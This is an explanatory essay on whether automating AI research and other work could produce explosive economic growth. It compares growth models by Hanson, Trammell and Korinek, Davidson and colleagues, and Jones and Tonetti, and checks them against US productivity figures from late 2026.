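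Writers disagree about how events compare with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario, published in 2025, in which AI research is rapidly automated. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Anthropic's speedup several months ahead of the scenario, whereas Naam argues that real research looks nothing like it. Work on well-specified tasks could speed up in line with the scenario's dates while messier research lagged behind.

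Naam also concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so. This record is a reason to take short timelines seriously, but it is weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research, because forecasters can underestimate future capabilities when companies buy more chips than expected.

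## From faster AI progress to faster economic growth

Faster research inside AI companies does not by itself make an economy grow faster, and an economy could speed up without it. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998), Hanson worked out how machines that merely replace human workers could make output double in months.

### Hanson's economy of machine workers

In the model, output depends on general technology, labour, computers and all other capital. As long as machine workers cost more than people, nobody builds them, and labour grows only as fast as the population. Once they become cheaper, companies can build as many as they need, at a price that keeps falling with the price of computers. The economy then settles at this growth rate:

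growth of output = (a + h × n + m × c) / (1 − k − m).

Here a is the growth of general technology (1% a year), n is population growth (1.5%) and c is the rate at which computer prices fall (about 35%, which halves them every two years). The other letters measure how much each input contributes to output: k for ordinary capital (0.5), h for human labour and m for computers, including machine workers. When machines replace people, labour's contribution moves from h to m:

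| Who does the work | h | m | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Mostly machines, with some jobs reserved for people | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months |

Growth rises tenfold for two reasons. Falling computer prices now make labour cheaper too, which raises the numerator of the growth-rate formula about fivefold. The economy also produces its own workers, which halves the denominator. If the contributions of capital, labour and computers are a fifth larger, output doubles in less than six months.

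Hanson calls these choices conservative, but the result depends heavily on how fast computer prices fall. If the price of a machine worker halved every ten years instead of every two, the formula would give growth of about 12.5%. If the price didn't fall at all, growth would be 4.3%, the rate Hanson started from. Automating physical work could therefore raise growth less, because robot bodies may not get cheaper as quickly as chips do.

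Other assumptions make the estimate too low. Hanson fixed the pace of invention in advance. When he instead let technology improve with production experience, lowering h from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, there was no steady growth rate and growth kept accelerating. A model this sensitive is a poor forecasting tool, but it shows how strongly machine labour and technical progress can reinforce each other.

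Hanson also set the elasticity of substitution between jobs at 1, so the jobs left to people slow growth without capping it. Economists who expect a gradual transition reject this assumption.

### Automating production and automating research

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) distinguishes between AI that produces goods and AI that produces ideas. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the models that followed and concludes that automating production is the more reliable route to fast growth. Automating research would speed up the shift to fast growth, but might not cause it alone.

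If machines can do all the work in production, they can build more machines. Suppose each machine produces half its own value in a year, people reinvest 40% of what the machines produce, and 5% of the machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 15% a year, without any new inventions. If inventors also raise the amount each machine produces, the growth rate rises.

Automated research produces more inventions, but people may still have to make the goods. Ideas may also get harder to find, and there may be a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. If so, growth could stay bounded no matter how many AI researchers there are.

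Natural resources could hold back both routes. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which everything can accumulate except land, their name for any input in fixed supply, which accounts for 5% of output. Long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by land's share, so if technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 20% a year. The same calculation gives 1.5% for today's economy, where capital accounts for about a third of output and labour is also scarce. In this model, land therefore prevents endless acceleration but still allows growth to rise more than tenfold.

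This result assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between land and everything else. If it were lower, a fixed resource would eventually stop growth. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this will happen soon, because natural resources account for less than 5% of output and that share isn't noticeably rising.

They also point out that full automation doesn't require a sudden advance in AI. As long as companies can build machines that do any job at some price, rising wages will eventually make those machines worth buying. If such a machine cost four times as much per year as a worker and wages rose 2% a year, companies would wait about 70 years before buying it. If the machine also became 10% cheaper every year, they would wait only about 11 years.

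### Sectors that improve one another

Most of the models so far treat software, or the whole economy, as a single technology. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of sectors instead. Better software can help chip designers, for example, and better chips can help programmers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

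Suppose that progress in software depends on the level of software to the power 0.6 and the level of chip design to the power 0.5. Progress in chip design depends on chip design to the power 0.6 and software to the power 0.5. Either sector's growth would slow on its own, but together they have a growth exponent of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, like the two weak feedbacks in the model Sandberg describes.

The links don't have to be equally strong. When neither sector can sustain its own acceleration, the pair can do so if

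link from software to chips × link from chips to software > (1 − software's own exponent) × (1 − chips' own exponent).

In the example, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the pair passes. For larger networks, Cunningham and colleagues require the dominant eigenvalue of the table of links to exceed 1. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the whole network amplifies growth once its parts are growing in step.

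Cunningham and colleagues also include the economic loops, in which better AI pays for more chips and data. The strengths of these loops add to that of the software loop, which is about 0.56 in their rough calibration. The economic loops would therefore have to contribute more than 0.44 for acceleration to sustain itself. They left the economic loops out of that calibration, partly because they expect larger loops to work more slowly.

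Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI fully automates software research and other sectors are only 5% automated, the model reaches a singularity within six years.

The two-sector condition helps explain how so little automation elsewhere could matter. Suppose software's own exponent is 0.95, the other sector's is 0.6, and 5% automation creates a link of 0.05 from software to the other sector. The link from that sector back to software then has to exceed only 0.4. If software's own exponent were 0.6, the link back would have to exceed 3.2. In this example, a small contribution from the other sector is enough only because software can almost sustain its own acceleration.

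The forecast therefore relies on high returns to software research, and the size of those returns is one of the least certain quantities in the debate. It also assumes that AI has fully automated that research, which companies had not achieved by late 2026. A minimum cycle time would rule out the singularity, though perhaps not an enormous boom. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough, but many economists doubt that it will.

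### Software, chip technology and chip production

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a rough research note from Forethought, estimate the chances that three separate feedback loops would accelerate once AI does all the work in them:

| Loop | What AI does | Return to research (r) | Chance of accelerating alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
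|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms and training | Around 1 | 50% | |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Builds more chips, using robots | Robustly above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The estimated return for chip technology starts at the historical figure of about 5. It falls to 3 because human thinking makes up only part of the research input (assumed to be 60%), then doubles because better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI. It then falls to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone, and falls further, by an unstated amount, because some experts think that chips are approaching physical limits. A return near 4 would be far above the threshold, so a probability of only 65% suggests limited confidence in these adjustments.

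The argument for chip production is simpler. Doubling the number of robots doubles the number of new robots they can build, which gives a return of 1, and any improvement the robots make to their own design raises it further. Scarce materials could reduce the return below 1, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

When loops operate together, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill add their returns, so two loops with returns of 0.7 each would jointly pass the threshold. But the returns may rise or fall together. If extra intelligence were of little use in research, all three loops would be weaker.

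Their odds leave out regulation and other human obstacles, and cover only whether progress would accelerate, not how fast it would be. The loop most likely to accelerate would probably also be the slowest to start, because factories take much longer to build than programs take to write. Chip production is also the most closely connected to the wider economy. Robots that could build and run a chip factory could probably do most other physical work, so this loop resembles the self-replicating machines in Trammell and Korinek's review.

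### One slow task

Many economists expect the transition to be gradual because producing almost anything takes several kinds of work. Suppose that each patient in a hospital needs nine hours of desk work and one hour of nursing, and that the staff work 1,000 hours a day altogether. They can treat 100 patients. Now suppose machines speed up the desk work, and the office staff retrain as nurses:

| Speed of desk work | Hours of work per patient | Patients per day | Share of hours spent nursing |
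|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 10 times faster | 1.9 | 526 | 53% |
| 100 times faster | 1.09 | 917 | 92% |
| 1,000 times faster | 1.009 | 991 | 99% |
| Instant | 1 | 1,000 | 100% |

The first tenfold improvement in computer speed makes the hospital more than five times as productive, while the third adds only 8%. Nursing caps output at 1,000 patients however fast the computers are. Once output is close to that cap, output per worker can grow much further only if nurses get faster. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. Work that improves slowly takes up a growing share of labour and spending, and eventually limits how fast the whole economy can grow.

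Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links. They estimate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at part of the economy's work while everything else stayed the same. The answer depends on that work's present share of output and on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. Their preferred value of σ is 0.3. The table shows output as a multiple of its present level:

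| Work done with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all paid labour (a third of output) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything except 5% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The third of output in the middle row roughly represents everything that people could do remotely on a computer. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred value, unlimited, free cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. The gain is this small partly because the calculation holds everything else fixed, so displaced workers do nothing. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. New investment would raise it further. The figures therefore illustrate weak links better than they forecast the effects of cognitive automation.

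### How slowly weak links give way

Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread and speed up research as well as production. They calibrate this model to the US economy since 1950. Over that period, machines took over many tasks and then improved at them much faster than people had. They estimate that without new automation after 1950, productivity growth in the private business sector up to 2023 would have been 87% lower.

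To measure how many tasks machines had taken over, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a method they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines' productivity at a given task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. Their conclusions are sensitive to ChatGPT's answers. If automation proceeded at half the rate it reported, this minimum falls to 0.1 points.

They simulate two futures. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of the whole private sector. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In the main version of each, people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero without quite reaching it:

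| | Historical pattern | Everything improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later on | 2.5% in 2075 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Strength of the combined feedback | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Long-run result | Growth slowly approaches 19% | Infinite income around 2060 |

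The strength of the feedback works like a growth exponent. Above a threshold of 1, growth accelerates enough for income to become infinite in a finite time. With a strength of 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2% a year, the simple formula for this singularity gives about 23 years. In the full simulation it takes about 40, because the limits imposed by weak links ease slowly.

Even in the gradual scenario, the economy would eventually grow by 19% a year. The scenario is also very close to the threshold for explosive growth, which is a feedback strength of 1. By Jones and Tonetti's own approximation, an initial automation rate of 1.75% instead of 1.7% would be enough to reach it. Nobody can measure automation that precisely, so we can't use the model to determine whether growth will eventually explode. The model is more informative about the next few decades. With the historical pattern, income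 per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. Whether machines eventually do every task or leave 3% to people makes no visible difference for 75 years.

In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks automated intelligence could well make growth accelerate, but only after machines have taken over the "vast majority of the weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title while accepting that AI itself will keep improving rapidly.

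The transistor comparison shows that a huge improvement in one input can have a modest effect. It is weaker evidence about AI that could also decide what to compute. Jones also warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing its risks forward. An AI that was superhuman only at programming might add little to output, yet someone could use it to attack the financial system.

### Replies to the weak-link argument

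In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. But the two sides could accept all of Jones and Tonetti's equations and still make very different forecasts if they expected AI to take over tasks at different speeds.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because the blogger expects earlier automation. The post compares this with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, a figure that was just under 10% in the March 2026 version of their paper.

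In their equations, once capital's share of income has stabilized, growth in income per person is roughly 0.5% plus 1.43 times the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The 0.5% is how fast people improve at their own tasks, and the 1.43 comes from setting σ at 0.3. The higher forecast of 30% growth therefore requires machines to take over about 21% of the remaining tasks each year, roughly twelve times the historical rate. If this began in 2026 and continued until 2040, people would be left with about 4% of the tasks they do now.

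The historical rate is weak evidence against such an extraordinary pace, because between 1950 and 2023 engineers mostly had to design a different machine for each kind of task, whereas a sufficiently general AI could take over thousands of office tasks at once. Physical tasks are a stronger reason for doubt. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Better reasoning alone won't automate these jobs, and customers may prefer a person for some of them even if a robot can do the work.

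Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which part of the economy could still grow rapidly despite such preferences. Machines might build other machines without human help while people remained essential for consumer services. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and people in those services were 1, and machines contributed a third, a machine stock growing at 15% a year would raise consumption by about 5% a year. With a lower elasticity, human labour would limit consumption even while the machine sector grew rapidly. Most people could then experience an industrial explosion mainly as cheap manufactured goods.

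### When AI accelerates but output doesn't

AI might also get better mainly at improving AI, the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe. The software loop needs only the capabilities that help find better algorithms, not the broad ones that raise economic output.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and four times in the third. If each doubling raises broad capability by 10% in the first year, 4% in the second and 1.5% in the third, broad capability grows by 10%, then about 8%, then about 6%. AI research would be accelerating while AI's usefulness outside AI research grew more slowly each year.

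AI could get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at most other work. Computers can easily check whether an algorithm runs faster, which makes the skill easy to train, while many other jobs offer neither quick feedback nor enough data. Much of mathematics and programming is also easy to check, however, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that narrow skills might eventually spill over into other work. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast applies to well-specified tasks, so it is consistent with either narrow or broad acceleration.

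Research in other fields could spread the gains to the rest of the economy, but it has weak links of its own. A drug company whose AI designs molecules in minutes still has to test them in patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) shows that a small improvement in research machines speeds up progress in proportion to their share of research spending. If machines account for a fifth of spending on drug research, making them 10% better speeds up that research by only about 2%. Further improvements have a smaller effect unless the machines also take over more of the tasks.

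### The US economy in late 2026

In Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios, income per person would by now be growing by about 2% a year if the historical pattern continued, and by 4% to 6% if machines everywhere improved like computers.

Total output is a poor guide to what AI can do, because building a data centre adds to output even if nobody uses it. Spending on data centres could be an early stage of the economic loop, in which AI companies use revenue and investors' money to buy more chips, but an ordinary investment boom would look the same.

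Output per hour worked is a better measure of whether AI is replacing or assisting labour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) reports that it was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years.

That is much closer to the historical pattern than to the computer-industry scenario. But that scenario starts in 2020, and the same acceleration could still begin later. Such ordinary growth in hourly output is good evidence that no economic takeoff had begun in the United States by late 2026, but poor evidence about whether AI research is accelerating. Jones and Tonetti calculate that even perfect software would raise output by only about 1–2%, less than the economy normally grows in a year.
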